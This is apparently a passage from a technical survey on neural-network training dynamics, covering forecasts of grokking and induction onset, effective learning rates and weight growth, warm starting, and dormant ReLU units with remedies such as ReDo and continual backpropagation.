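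In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained forecasters that combine several internal measurements to predict grokking, and to predict when small language models gain a copying ability. Howe scored the forecasters on how early they raised an alarm and how often the alarm was false.

| Signal | Runs with the event | Lead before the event | Error of the forecast time | Runs without the event |
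|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect (Xu) | 27 | 200 to 112,000 steps | No usable forecast | 2 in the main sweeps |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | 10 | 1,020 steps on average | About ±6,000 steps | A different architecture, where entropy also fell |
| Class separation (Golwala) | 8 in the main test | 950 steps on average | No forecast of the time | None without a later change to training |
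| Several measurements (Howe, grokking in image classifiers) | Part of a set of 466 runs | 10,400 steps (median) | Alarm only | At least 5 in each test set |
| Precursor circuit (Howe, language models) | 30 | 975 steps (median) | ±150 steps | 15, no false alarms |

The lead times can't be compared directly, because grokking takes much longer on some tasks than on others and each study set its own threshold. Class separation, for example, preceded grokking by 950 steps on modular multiplication, where networks grokked after about 5,000 steps, and by 14,800 steps out of 20,200 in a single run on permutations. The order of the signals also depends on the task. The weight norm lagged behind grokking by 450 steps on multiplication but preceded it by 12,600 on permutations.

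The lead can also disappear with more training data. When Golwala trained on 40 percent of the table instead of 30, class separation crossed its threshold 500 steps after grokking, and with 50 percent it crossed at the same time as grokking. These were single runs, but the pattern is plausible because more data shortens the delay before generalization, which leaves less time for a warning. Measuring class separation also requires labeled examples that the network hasn't trained on. The same examples can be used to measure test accuracy directly, so the only advantage of class separation is the earlier warning.

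### Networks that never generalize

A signal that always precedes grokking may also appear in networks that never grok. Checking this requires runs in which generalization doesn't happen, and most of these studies have few. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the commutator defect began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization in all 12 runs that grokked modular arithmetic. But early in training, the defect's curves for tasks that later grokked overlapped with its curves for tasks that never did. The paper concludes that the rise is a precondition for grokking but can't show in advance which tasks will generalize. Xu also found one network that grokked without crossing the threshold, so the rise can be absent.

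Spectral entropy has the same weakness. Truong, Truong and colleagues saw it fall in simple feed-forward networks that did not grok. They conclude that the fall is necessary but not sufficient for generalization in their setting.

Howe tested false alarms most thoroughly. On image classifiers, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 percent of the delay. It raised no alarms on networks that had learned a structure unsuited to the task. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 percent. Some arithmetic networks had formed the right internal structure but could not generalize for another reason. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking.

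The forecasts were also sensitive to changes in training. Howe fitted them to ordinary image-classifier runs and then tested them on runs with interventions, some of which held the norm fixed. On these runs, the forecast based on the norm gave a median warning of zero steps, and the one that combined several measurements also failed. A simpler measure of the internal representations still gave 16,400 steps of warning, but measures of this kind raised more false alarms in other experiments. Another measure, which needed no labels, at first gave 34,200 steps of warning but failed a confirmation test on new runs because it had mostly been detecting Howe's interventions.

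### From an alarm to a date

A warning that grokking is coming is less useful if it could come in 1,000 steps or in 100,000. Xu fitted a formula to the lead times on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions:

$$\text{lead} = 0.149 \times T_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}$$

The fit explains 99 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale, but the formula requires the time of grokking as an input, which is unknown until grokking happens.

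The time of the alarm may not be enough to determine $T_{\text{grok}}$. The alarm comes at $T_{\text{grok}}$ minus the lead, and for an alarm at step 1,500 this equation has two solutions, one near step 4,700 and the other near step 29,000. In two of Xu's runs with the same learning rate, the alarm also came at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. For runs longer than about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead longer than the run itself.

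The close fit is also less impressive than it looks. When alarms come early and grokking times vary widely, the lead nearly equals the grokking time, so the two are bound to correlate. For example, an alarm that went off at step 1,000 in every run would be useless, but its lead would be 1,000 steps for a network that groks at step 2,000 and 99,000 for one that groks at step 100,000. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 1.17, almost the same as Xu's 1.18.

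Spectral entropy does give a forecast that needs no future information about the run in question. The formula of Truong, Truong and colleagues is

$$\text{remaining steps} = 245{,}000 \times (\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}$$

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts grokking in about 4,700 more steps. Its constants come from other runs on the same task, so a new task would first require some completed runs. The paper reports an average error of 3.2 percent on runs left out of the fit, but that figure is for predictions made one step before grokking. Over the whole plateau, the formula explains about half of the variation in the remaining time, and its 95 percent interval is about 6,000 steps either way, in runs that grokked after 14,360 steps on average. In the same comparison, the norm explains only about 7 percent of the variation.

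The 0.609 in the formula is the average entropy at the moment of grokking. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so a network can generalize while its entropy is still above the supposed threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a separate rule, which predicts grokking when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps.

### A forecast that held up on new runs

The most precise forecasts so far concern a different event, the onset of induction, which is the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Howe trained 30 two-layer language models with identical settings and different random seeds. Each model learned induction abruptly, at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Induction depends on an earlier circuit, an attention head that looks at the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head to predict when induction would appear.

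The models formed this head in almost the same order as they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning time was 975 steps. A threshold on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared. Howe used 15 of the models to calibrate a forecast that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was correct for all of the other 15. With the rule fixed in advance, it was also correct for all 10 models with a different width and 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

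Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. It did go off in all 10 such models trained on another language, which was designed so that attending to the previous token was useful even without induction. Requiring an early sign of copying as well removed these false alarms.

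Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap of about 975 steps between the alarm and the ability. Across 80 runs, however, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Unlike Xu's formula, this rule requires only the alarm time. For an alarm at step 5,000, it predicts that the ability will appear at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe set the range in advance and tested it on five models with a new learning rate. In all five, the ability appeared within the predicted range.

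This shows that internal measurements can predict how networks trained with the same settings will later differ. But the method requires a known precursor of the ability, and Howe tested it on only one ability in small models. The result also doesn't show that grokking is equally predictable, because these models did not have a memorizing solution to replace.

Any such forecast also depends on training continuing as before. When class separation crossed its threshold, Golwala changed the training settings of three networks that would otherwise have grokked after 5,567 steps on average. Cutting weight decay to a tenth raised the average to 16,267 steps. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, two of the three had still not generalized at step 20,000.

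## Weight size, step size and the ability to change features

A learning rate that suits a network early in training can become too small later, because weights usually grow during training and a step of the same length then changes them by a smaller proportion. In a network with normalization layers, this growth can slow later learning without changing the network's outputs.

### The effective learning rate

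Suppose a network's loss ignores the overall scale of its weights, so that $L(c\theta) = L(\theta)$ for any positive number $c$. LayerNorm has this effect on the weights that feed into it. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$c\,\nabla L(c\theta) = \nabla L(\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla L(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Weights that are $c$ times as large therefore have a gradient only $1/c$ times as large. Under gradient descent, the step shrinks by a factor of $c$ while the weights have grown by the same factor, so the step relative to the weights shrinks by $c^2$. Optimizers like Adam largely remove the gradient's size from the step, which leaves only the growth of the weights. The effective learning rate is therefore

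$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\ \text{ for Adam-like optimizers}$$

Doubling the weight norm quarters the first and halves the second.

For example, take a model with two weights and the output $w_2/\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, which depends only on the direction of the weights. The weights (1, 0) and (2, 0) both give 0. If the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error moves (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) to (2, 0.05). The first pair turns by 5.7 degrees and the second by 1.4. With a fixed step length of 0.1, as in an Adam-like optimizer, they turn by 5.7 and 2.9 degrees.

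Gradient descent also makes such weights grow. Rescaling them doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to them and every step makes them longer. For instance, the step to (1, 0.1) raises the norm from 1 to 1.005. *SingularClip* lists the resulting decay of the effective learning rate among the mechanisms of plasticity loss.

In the toy network with output $abx$, which has no normalization, large weights instead make the output respond more strongly to each step.

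### Normalize-and-project

In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether weight growth slows learning. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with random labels, then replaced the labels with new random ones 500 times. The weights grew and the network got worse at learning new labels both with and without LayerNorm. The outputs became unstably sensitive to changes in the weights without LayerNorm and much less sensitive with it.

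Rescaling the LayerNorm network's weights to their initial norm after every task did not change its outputs, but it let the network keep learning new labels about as well as a freshly initialized one. Weight size therefore caused the slowdown in this network, and no test of its outputs could have shown this. Because the labels were random, the experiment tests only trainability.

Normalize-and-project generalizes this repair. It adds a normalization layer before every nonlinear step and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm. The effective learning rate is then the one the experimenter sets.

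An experiment confirmed that weight growth acts as a hidden learning-rate schedule. Two networks started from the same weights and trained on the same data, but only one had fixed weight norms. With the same learning rate, their learning curves differed slightly. When the learning rate of the fixed-norm network was adjusted layer by layer to match the other's effective rate, the two trained identically.

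Across 200 label changes, the method also improved almost every other plasticity remedy the team combined it with, and it made the differences between the remedies much smaller. Some of these remedies may therefore work partly by limiting weight growth.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) interprets normalize-and-project differently. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and fixing its norm fixes the average of the squared amounts. In a fully normalized network, the two interpretations are hard to tell apart because the overall amount of stretching affects learning only through the step size.

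*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that rescaling each layer's weights to their initial norm slowed optimization. LayerNorm with a mild penalty on large weights worked better and almost eliminated plasticity loss in the classification tasks.

### Replacing old features

In their 2025 paper on grokking and nonstationarity, Lyle and colleagues propose that grokking and recovery from early training depend on the same process. In both cases, the network fits its current training data with unsuitable features and has to replace them to generalize well. In grokking, the unsuitable features are mostly the random ones the network started with, and after a warm start they are ones it learned from earlier data. If this is right, a change that speeds up grokking should also help a warm-started network generalize.

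Their proposed change is to raise the effective learning rate again after it has fallen, which they call re-warming. They use normalize-and-project to stop weight growth from canceling the increase. A simplified calculation shows why this should change features faster. If updates behave like random noise of size $\sigma$, one step turns a layer's representation of an input by an angle $\varphi$ with

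$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2\sigma^2/\alpha^2}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the factor by which the layer's weights have grown. With $\eta\sigma = 0.1$, the turn is 5.7 degrees at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.9 degrees at $\alpha = 2$, the same as in the two-weight example.

The team measures feature change in two ways. The first tracks which inputs a layer represents as similar. Let $F_t$ be a table of the layer's outputs at step $t$, with one row per input. The change over the next $T$ steps is

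$$\Delta_C = \lVert C_t - C_{t+T}\rVert, \qquad C_t = \frac{F_tF_t^\top}{\lVert F_t\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a layer with two units represents two inputs identically, both as (1, 0), and later represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). All four entries of $C$ start at 0.5. The two that compare different inputs fall to 0, so $\Delta_C$ is about 0.71. Rotating or rescaling all the representations together would give a $\Delta_C$ of zero.

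The second measure, $\Delta_A$, measures changes in which units are active on each input. The table $A_t$ has a 1 for each unit and input where the unit's output is above zero, and a 0 elsewhere, so $\Delta_A = \lVert A_t - A_{t+T}\rVert$ grows with the number of entries that switch. It does not capture changes in how strongly an active unit responds. Neither measure shows whether the new features are better than the old ones.

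### Inducing grokking with a higher learning rate

Lyle and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 117 for a million steps, using 20 percent of the pairs. Almost all the networks fitted their training data within about 1,000 steps.

The first experiment used a network without LayerNorm. The team varied the learning rate and weight decay, either letting the weight norm change freely or regularly rescaling the weights to their original norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently. The others did so only with strong weight decay, and the learning rate affected them more than weight decay did. The team concluded that the effective learning rate, not the norm by itself, was responsible for grokking.

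With LayerNorm added, the rescaled networks failed to generalize at all. The team attributes the failure to LayerNorm making the inputs to the attention layer much larger, which concentrated attention on too few tokens and made it hard to train. A network whose weight norm is free to change can compensate by shrinking its attention weights, but rescaling prevents this. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's own scale parameters restored generalization.

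*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) reports a similar problem in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. With LayerNorm only on the inputs that determine where attention goes, attention became more concentrated and the network did not generalize within 10,000 passes through the data. LayerNorm on the inputs to the later feed-forward layers sped up grokking more than any other placement tested.

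In the most direct test of re-warming, Lyle and colleagues used the repaired version of their network, with LayerNorm, fixed weight norms and decay on the scale parameters. They first trained it at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised the rate at a chosen step. Raising it to 0.01 produced a burst of feature change followed by grokking, even when the increase came after several hundred thousand steps. Raising it to 0.001 produced neither. So a network that has memorized its data can remain able to generalize for a long time without doing so, and whether it generalizes can depend on the size of its later steps.

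The experiment shows that the same intervention affects both feature change and grokking, but not that grokking requires feature change to return suddenly. Singh, Misra and Orvieto found that features changed continuously throughout training, including before generalization. They also found that the learning rate matters when a network's output is multiplied by a constant to make it lazier, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. With the AdamW optimizer, a larger constant delayed grokking if the learning rate was reduced to match, as Kumar's method prescribes, but a smaller constant delayed it if the learning rate stayed fixed. Some apparent effects of laziness may therefore be effects of step size.

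*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a large learning rate finds useful features quickly when data are plentiful. When data are limited, a smaller learning rate may be necessary to keep the network near features that generalize.

### The conflict with the norm clamp

Truong and colleagues clamped the weight norm at a fixed value and varied the learning rate separately, and their results seem to contradict this emphasis on the effective learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, raising the norm 1.5-fold lengthened the median time to grokking about 19-fold. Changing the learning rate eightfold altered that time by a factor of 3.2 at most.

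These networks trained with AdamW, so their effective learning rate was roughly $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$. If only this ratio mattered, a 1.5-fold rise in the norm would have the same effect as cutting the learning rate by a third. Judging by how these networks responded to the learning rate, that would slow grokking by perhaps 30 percent. The extremes of the experiment are even harder to explain:

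| Held norm | Learning rate | Effective rate, relative to the first row | Median step of grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,492 |
| 71.0 | 0.008 | 5.2 | 16,893 |

The second group had five times the effective learning rate but took 11 times as long.

Normalization is the most likely reason for the conflict. The clamped networks had none, so a larger weight norm also made their outputs larger, which can delay grokking for reasons unrelated to step size. In the re-warming experiment, LayerNorm removed much of that effect. Truong and colleagues found that clamping any one group of weights mattered much less in a model with LayerNorm.

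This doesn't explain the first experiment of Lyle and colleagues, in which the networks had no LayerNorm either. But rescaling those networks probably kept their norm low as well as raising their effective learning rate, because weights usually grow while a network memorizes and rescaling held them at their initial size. Judging by the clamp results, a low norm should itself speed up grokking, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

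The learning rate can also affect grokking indirectly, through the size of the weights. Under the delay law in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a higher learning rate makes weight decay shrink the weights faster, so grokking happens sooner. The clamp cancels this shrinking. If weight decay worked the same way in the networks where Lyle and colleagues let the weights change size, this would help explain why the learning rate mattered so much there.

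The two studies also covered different conditions. Truong and colleagues used 40 percent of a smaller addition table and learning rates between 0.001 and 0.008, all of which led to grokking. Lyle and colleagues used 20 percent of their larger table, and a rate of 0.001 was too low for grokking. The learning rate could matter much more near the lowest value that works than above it. A run that failed at 0.001 might also have grokked with more time, as the networks with the highest clamped norms did.

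The experiments suggest that weight size affects learning in two ways. It determines how large each step is relative to the weights, and in networks without normalization it also sets the scale of the outputs. The clamp results imply that the second effect can be much larger than the first.

A network's response to training can change even when its weight norm and learning rate stay constant. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, saved the full training state at many points on the plateau before grokking, then briefly raised or lowered weight decay from each. Their main task was to tell whether two numbers are both even or both odd. In one run, the network fitted its data by epoch 375 and generalized near epoch 9,600. Brief changes to weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of grokking unpredictably. After that, stronger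 weight decay brought grokking forward and weaker weight decay delayed it.

Across 30 runs on this task, the weight norm stayed, without intervention, within about 4 percent of the value it had when the network first fitted the data. Two checkpoints with almost the same norm and the same near-chance test accuracy could therefore respond very differently to the same change in training.

### Warm starting

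Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, showed that early training can harm later generalization even when the early and late data come from the same source. They trained image classifiers to convergence on half of the training data, then on all of it, and compared them with classifiers trained on all the data from random weights. An 18-layer network trained with Adam gave these test accuracies:

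| Image collection | Warm start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The warm start did not lower training accuracy. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to do harm. Warm-starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, which has no hidden features to replace.

Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the randomly started ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from. This fits the idea that a network must replace its old features, but it also means these networks gained nothing from their earlier training.

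Warm starting mostly harms generalization, not trainability. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of network on small subsets of the data with some wrong labels, then on the complete, correctly labeled data. The networks still reached near-perfect training accuracy. Four methods designed to preserve trainability made the training loss fall faster, but none improved test accuracy. Weight size did not correlate consistently with test accuracy either.

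Lyle and colleagues tested whether re-warming, or raising the learning rate again, could undo the harm. They trained networks on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then on the full dataset for another 70, re-warming at the start of the second stage. When weight norms were fixed, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. When weights were unconstrained, the networks that had started with less data ended with lower accuracy, even with the same learning-rate schedule. Updates were similar in size in both versions, but the unconstrained networks' features changed less by both measures during the second stage.

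The best evidence for the proposed link with grokking is that an intervention that induced grokking also removed the harm from a warm start. The increase in learning rate did not have to coincide with the arrival of new data. However, when some layers had lower learning rates than others, the rate sometimes had to exceed its original maximum to remove the harm completely. Restoring the original effective learning rate may therefore not be enough to replace learned features.

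### Shrink-and-perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a different remedy, which they called shrink-and-perturb. When new data arrive, it multiplies every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

In one test, an 18-layer network received CIFAR-10 pictures 1,000 at a time. With $\lambda = 0.6$, it generalized as well as a network retrained from random weights after every batch, but trained much faster.

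Multiplying the weights by $\lambda = 0.6$ raises the effective learning rate by a factor of 1.7 with Adam and 2.8 with gradient descent, so the method's success fits the account of Lyle and colleagues. Shrinking the weights can also change the outputs. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases or normalization, the same $\lambda$ reduces a logit of 5 to 1.08, so the network predicts the same label with much less confidence.

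Ash and Adams attribute the benefit to this drop in confidence. A warm-started network already fits its old examples, so new examples produce much larger gradients and dominate training. Shrinking the weights raises the loss on the old examples too, which brings the gradients closer to balance.

Their controls suggest that lowering confidence is not enough. Neither shrinking only the last layer nor penalizing confident predictions solved the problem. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking made training much slower and only partly closed the gap. These results are consistent with an effect of step size but don't isolate it. Normalize-and-project is a cleaner test because rescaling the weights of a fully normalized network doesn't change its outputs.

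Shrink-and-perturb can also help when the data never change. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 15,000 image classifiers and applied the method at intervals. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 83.8 to 88.8 percent when training used no other techniques to improve generalization. With well-tuned data augmentation, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule, accuracy was 94.7 percent with the method and 95.0 percent without it. These ordinary techniques may therefore provide much of the same benefit, and two of them, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, also control the size of steps relative to weights. When the training data contained wrong labels, though, the method helped even with these techniques well tuned.

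### Mixed results in reinforcement learning

Keeping an agent's effective learning rate high can hurt its performance, even though the agent must keep learning from new data as its behavior improves. When Lyle and colleagues applied normalize-and-project with a constant learning rate to Rainbow, an agent that plays Atari games, scores often fell. Lowering the rate steadily during training restored the scores. In ordinary agents, weight growth apparently provides a useful, unplanned reduction in step size.

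That reduction becomes harmful when the task changes. The team had agents play ten games in turn for 20 million frames each, then repeat the cycle. Each time the game changed, they reset the optimizer and learning-rate schedule but kept the weights. In the second round, the ordinary agent performed poorly on all the games, while the agent with normalize-and-project learned about as well as a new one.

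In the later paper, Lyle and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate within single games. For a Rainbow agent with fixed weight norms, the effects varied between games, and the final scores were about the same as with one gradual reduction. They attributed most of the benefit to spending enough time at particular learning rates, not to the later increases.

The cycles helped more when agents made four times as many updates per frame as usual. They beat both a constant high learning rate and a constant low one in several games, but training was sometimes unstable, as in Seaquest. Stopping the cycles after 40 million frames and keeping the learning rate low gave large, consistent improvements over continuing them. Agents may need large steps to replace early features, but they also need small steps to refine what they have learned.

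## Units that stop responding and stop learning

When weights are large relative to the training steps, a whole layer learns slowly. Individual units can also stop learning altogether. A ReLU unit stops learning when its weighted input is negative for every example in the data.

### Why a dead unit gets no gradient

With inputs $x$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ called the bias, a ReLU unit's weighted sum $z$ and output $h$ are

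$$z = w\cdot x + b, \qquad h = \max(0, z)$$

Suppose the unit adds $vh$ to the network's output $f$, where $v$ is its outgoing weight. By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,v\,h'(z)\,x$$

Here $h'(z)$ is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. When an example makes $z$ negative, $h$ and $h'(z)$ are both zero, so both gradients are zero. A dead unit has negative $z$ on every example, so the loss gradient never changes its weights, however large the network's error.

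A unit can also contribute nothing without being dead. For example, two networks each have one hidden unit, no bias, and inputs that are never negative, such as pixel brightness. One has $w=-1, v=1$, so its unit is never active. The other has $w=1, v=0$, so its unit is active but doesn't affect the output. Both networks output 0 for every such input.

We now train both on an example in which the input 1 should give 1, using half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1:

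| Hidden unit | Output before | First gradient for $w$ | First gradient for $v$ | Output after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never active ($w=-1, v=1$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active, outgoing weight zero ($w=1, v=0$) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.76 |

The active unit's outgoing weight changes on the first step, and its incoming weight starts changing on the second. The dead unit's weights don't change.

### The dormancy score

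Counting dead units misses those that are active but only very weakly. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score each unit by its average activation relative to its layer. For unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

A unit is dormant at threshold $\tau$ if $s_i \le \tau$. For example, if four units have average activations of 3.6, 2.8, 1.5 and 0.1, dividing each by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 1.8, 1.4, 0.75 and 0.05. The last unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.025. At a threshold of 0, only units that are never active on the data count as dormant. Sokar and colleagues used all three thresholds in different experiments, so a percentage of dormant units is hard to interpret without its threshold.

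The score ignores outgoing weights. In the example above, it would separate the two hidden units even though neither affects the output.

### How units die

A unit is more likely to die if its inputs are far from zero relative to how much they vary. Suppose a unit has one input, with a weight of −0.5 and no bias. If the input varies between −1 and 1, the unit is active about half the time. If it varies between 9 and 11, the weighted sum is always between −5.5 and −4.5, so the unit is dead.

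Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, measures this with a ratio called the offset, the length of the average input vector divided by the square root of the inputs' total variance. Norton trained agents to play Atari games with early layers that kept their random starting weights. The next layer, which did learn, had 64 units. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, and the inputs to this layer had a typical offset of 27.5. Only 3 to 6 of the 64 units were still alive after training. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, the offset fell below 1 and 59 to 63 units survived.

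The agents also learned much faster with the subtraction. All of them reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none did in 50 million steps without it. But changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

Large training steps can also kill units. With Adam, one step usually changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. If the changes to a unit's weights all push its sum in the same direction, they add up. At Norton's learning rate of 0.00025, and with inputs of size 1, a single step can move the sum by 0.78 in a unit with 3,136 inputs, but by only 0.016 in a unit with 64 inputs.

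In Breakout, the layer whose units had 3,136 inputs each lost a median of 75 percent of its units, compared with 27 percent in the next layer, whose units had 64 inputs each. Norton considers this evidence weaker than the evidence on offset, partly because the result depends on how one counts live units and partly because another theory predicts the same pattern.

Adam's steps can be much larger than the learning rate just after an abrupt change of task, because its running averages are out of date. Suppose the gradient for one weight jumps from almost zero to 1 and stays there. At the default settings, the average of gradients moves 10 percent of the way toward each new gradient, but the average of squared gradients moves only 0.1 percent. After 12 steps the averages are about 0.72 and 0.012. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives a step 6.6 times the learning rate. If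 both averages moved 10 percent of the way, the step would never exceed the learning rate.

The random-label experiment in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, described earlier, shows that such steps can disable individual units. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and memorized labels for 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. When training diverged after the labels changed, most of the ReLU units stopped responding, and the network did very poorly on a task that a fresh network could solve perfectly. Updating the average of squared gradients 100 times as fast and adding 0.001 to it before taking the square root prevented the collapse.

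### Dormancy and changing targets

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily in DQN, an agent that learns to play Atari games by estimating future rewards. The share rose faster when the agent made more updates per step of play.

To find out why, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Dormancy fell over time when the labels stayed the same, but when the team shuffled the labels at intervals, dormancy jumped at every shuffle. An agent's targets also change, because they depend on the network's own estimates. Dormancy still rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but it fell when the team also fixed the targets. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

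The team also took an agent with many dormant units and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. The first agent's performance got worse during this training, while a freshly initialized network's improved. As with plasticity injection, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dormancy from the effects of other differences between trained and fresh weights.

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* measured the relationship between dead units and accuracy more directly, in a large comparison of activation functions. It trained networks on CIFAR-100 in 20 stages of five classes each, replaying some stored examples from earlier stages. Networks with fewer than about 8 percent dead units consistently reached a final accuracy of 27 to 33 percent. With more than 25 percent dead units, accuracy was 20 percent or lower. The correlation between the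 share of dead units and accuracy was −0.51, so dead units account for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Final accuracy is averaged over all the stages, so it also reflects how well a network remembers old classes.

In the same study, a unit's response to negative sums mattered much more when the data kept changing. The study compared ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero, with functions that multiply them by a small slope, which lets some gradient through. When networks saw all the classes together, ReLU scored 72.1 percent and the best alternative scored 73.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the classes arrived in stages, the scores were 24.4 and 33.0 percent.

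### Resetting units

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, checks for dormant units at regular intervals, gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. In the example with two networks, this would turn the dead unit into one that is active but has no effect yet. At a dormancy threshold of 0, the reset restores the unit's ability to learn and, like plasticity injection, leaves the network's outputs on the data unchanged. In practice, a threshold of 0.1 gave better scores than 0, although it changes the outputs slightly.

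On 17 Atari games, making more updates per step of play normally made DQN's scores collapse, but with ReDo the extra updates improved them. At four times the usual number of updates, ReDo also beat weight decay and periodic resets of a whole layer. Making the network up to four times as wide helped much less.

Resetting random units, or the most active ones, ruined performance. This control shows that ReDo's choice of units matters, but it doesn't prove that dormancy had been limiting the agent, because resetting active units destroys useful features.

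Dohare and colleagues reset units continually instead of at intervals. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, ranks units by utility, a running average of a unit's activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. At each step it replaces a tiny fraction of the units, choosing those with the lowest utility. A new unit has zero utility because its outgoing weights start at zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates.

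On the long series of two-class ImageNet tasks, this worked better than anything else the team tried. On CIFAR-100, it eliminated the gap between the continually trained network and one retrained from scratch.

Another test used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk with PPO. Every 2 million steps, the friction of the floor changed. Ordinary PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse, while continual backpropagation with slight weight decay largely kept its ability to adapt. Even when the friction never changed, ordinary PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units went dormant during the run. Continual backpropagation did better here too, but without weight decay its results depended heavily on the settings.

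### Controlling how often units are active

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, try to prevent units from dying. They track each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active. A unit with a rate near 0 percent is dead or nearly so. A rate near 100 percent is also a problem, although the unit still receives gradients. A ReLU that is always active passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so it adds no nonlinearity to the network.

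In ordinary training on the ImageNet tasks, the first two layers stayed active while firing rates in the later layers fell toward zero. ReDo prevented most of this decline, but many units then fired on 75 to 95 percent of inputs.

The method adds a number $\beta$ to each unit's weighted sum. After every batch, it compares the unit's average firing rate $\bar\rho$ with a target range:

$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases}\beta + 0.001 & \text{if } \bar\rho \text{ is below the range}\\ \beta - 0.001 & \text{if } \bar\rho \text{ is above the range}\end{cases}$$

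This rule does not use gradient descent, so it also works on dead units. For example, if a unit's sum never rises above −0.5 and its inputs stay the same, the rule makes the unit active again within about 500 batches.

Robine and colleagues compared the method with both kinds of reset. The ImageNet figures are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 tasks, and the CIFAR-100 figures are averages over the final stages, as the number of classes approached 100:

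| Training method | ImageNet tasks | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| ReDo | 81.7% | 72.7% |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8% | 76.7% |
| Firing rates held near 50 percent | 89.8% | 78.0% |
| New network at every stage | – | 76.6% |

On CIFAR-100, controlling the firing rates did better than starting again with a new network, so the earlier training helped. Although ReDo succeeded in Atari games, on CIFAR-100 it did worse than no intervention and left more units dormant, 62 percent compared with 50.

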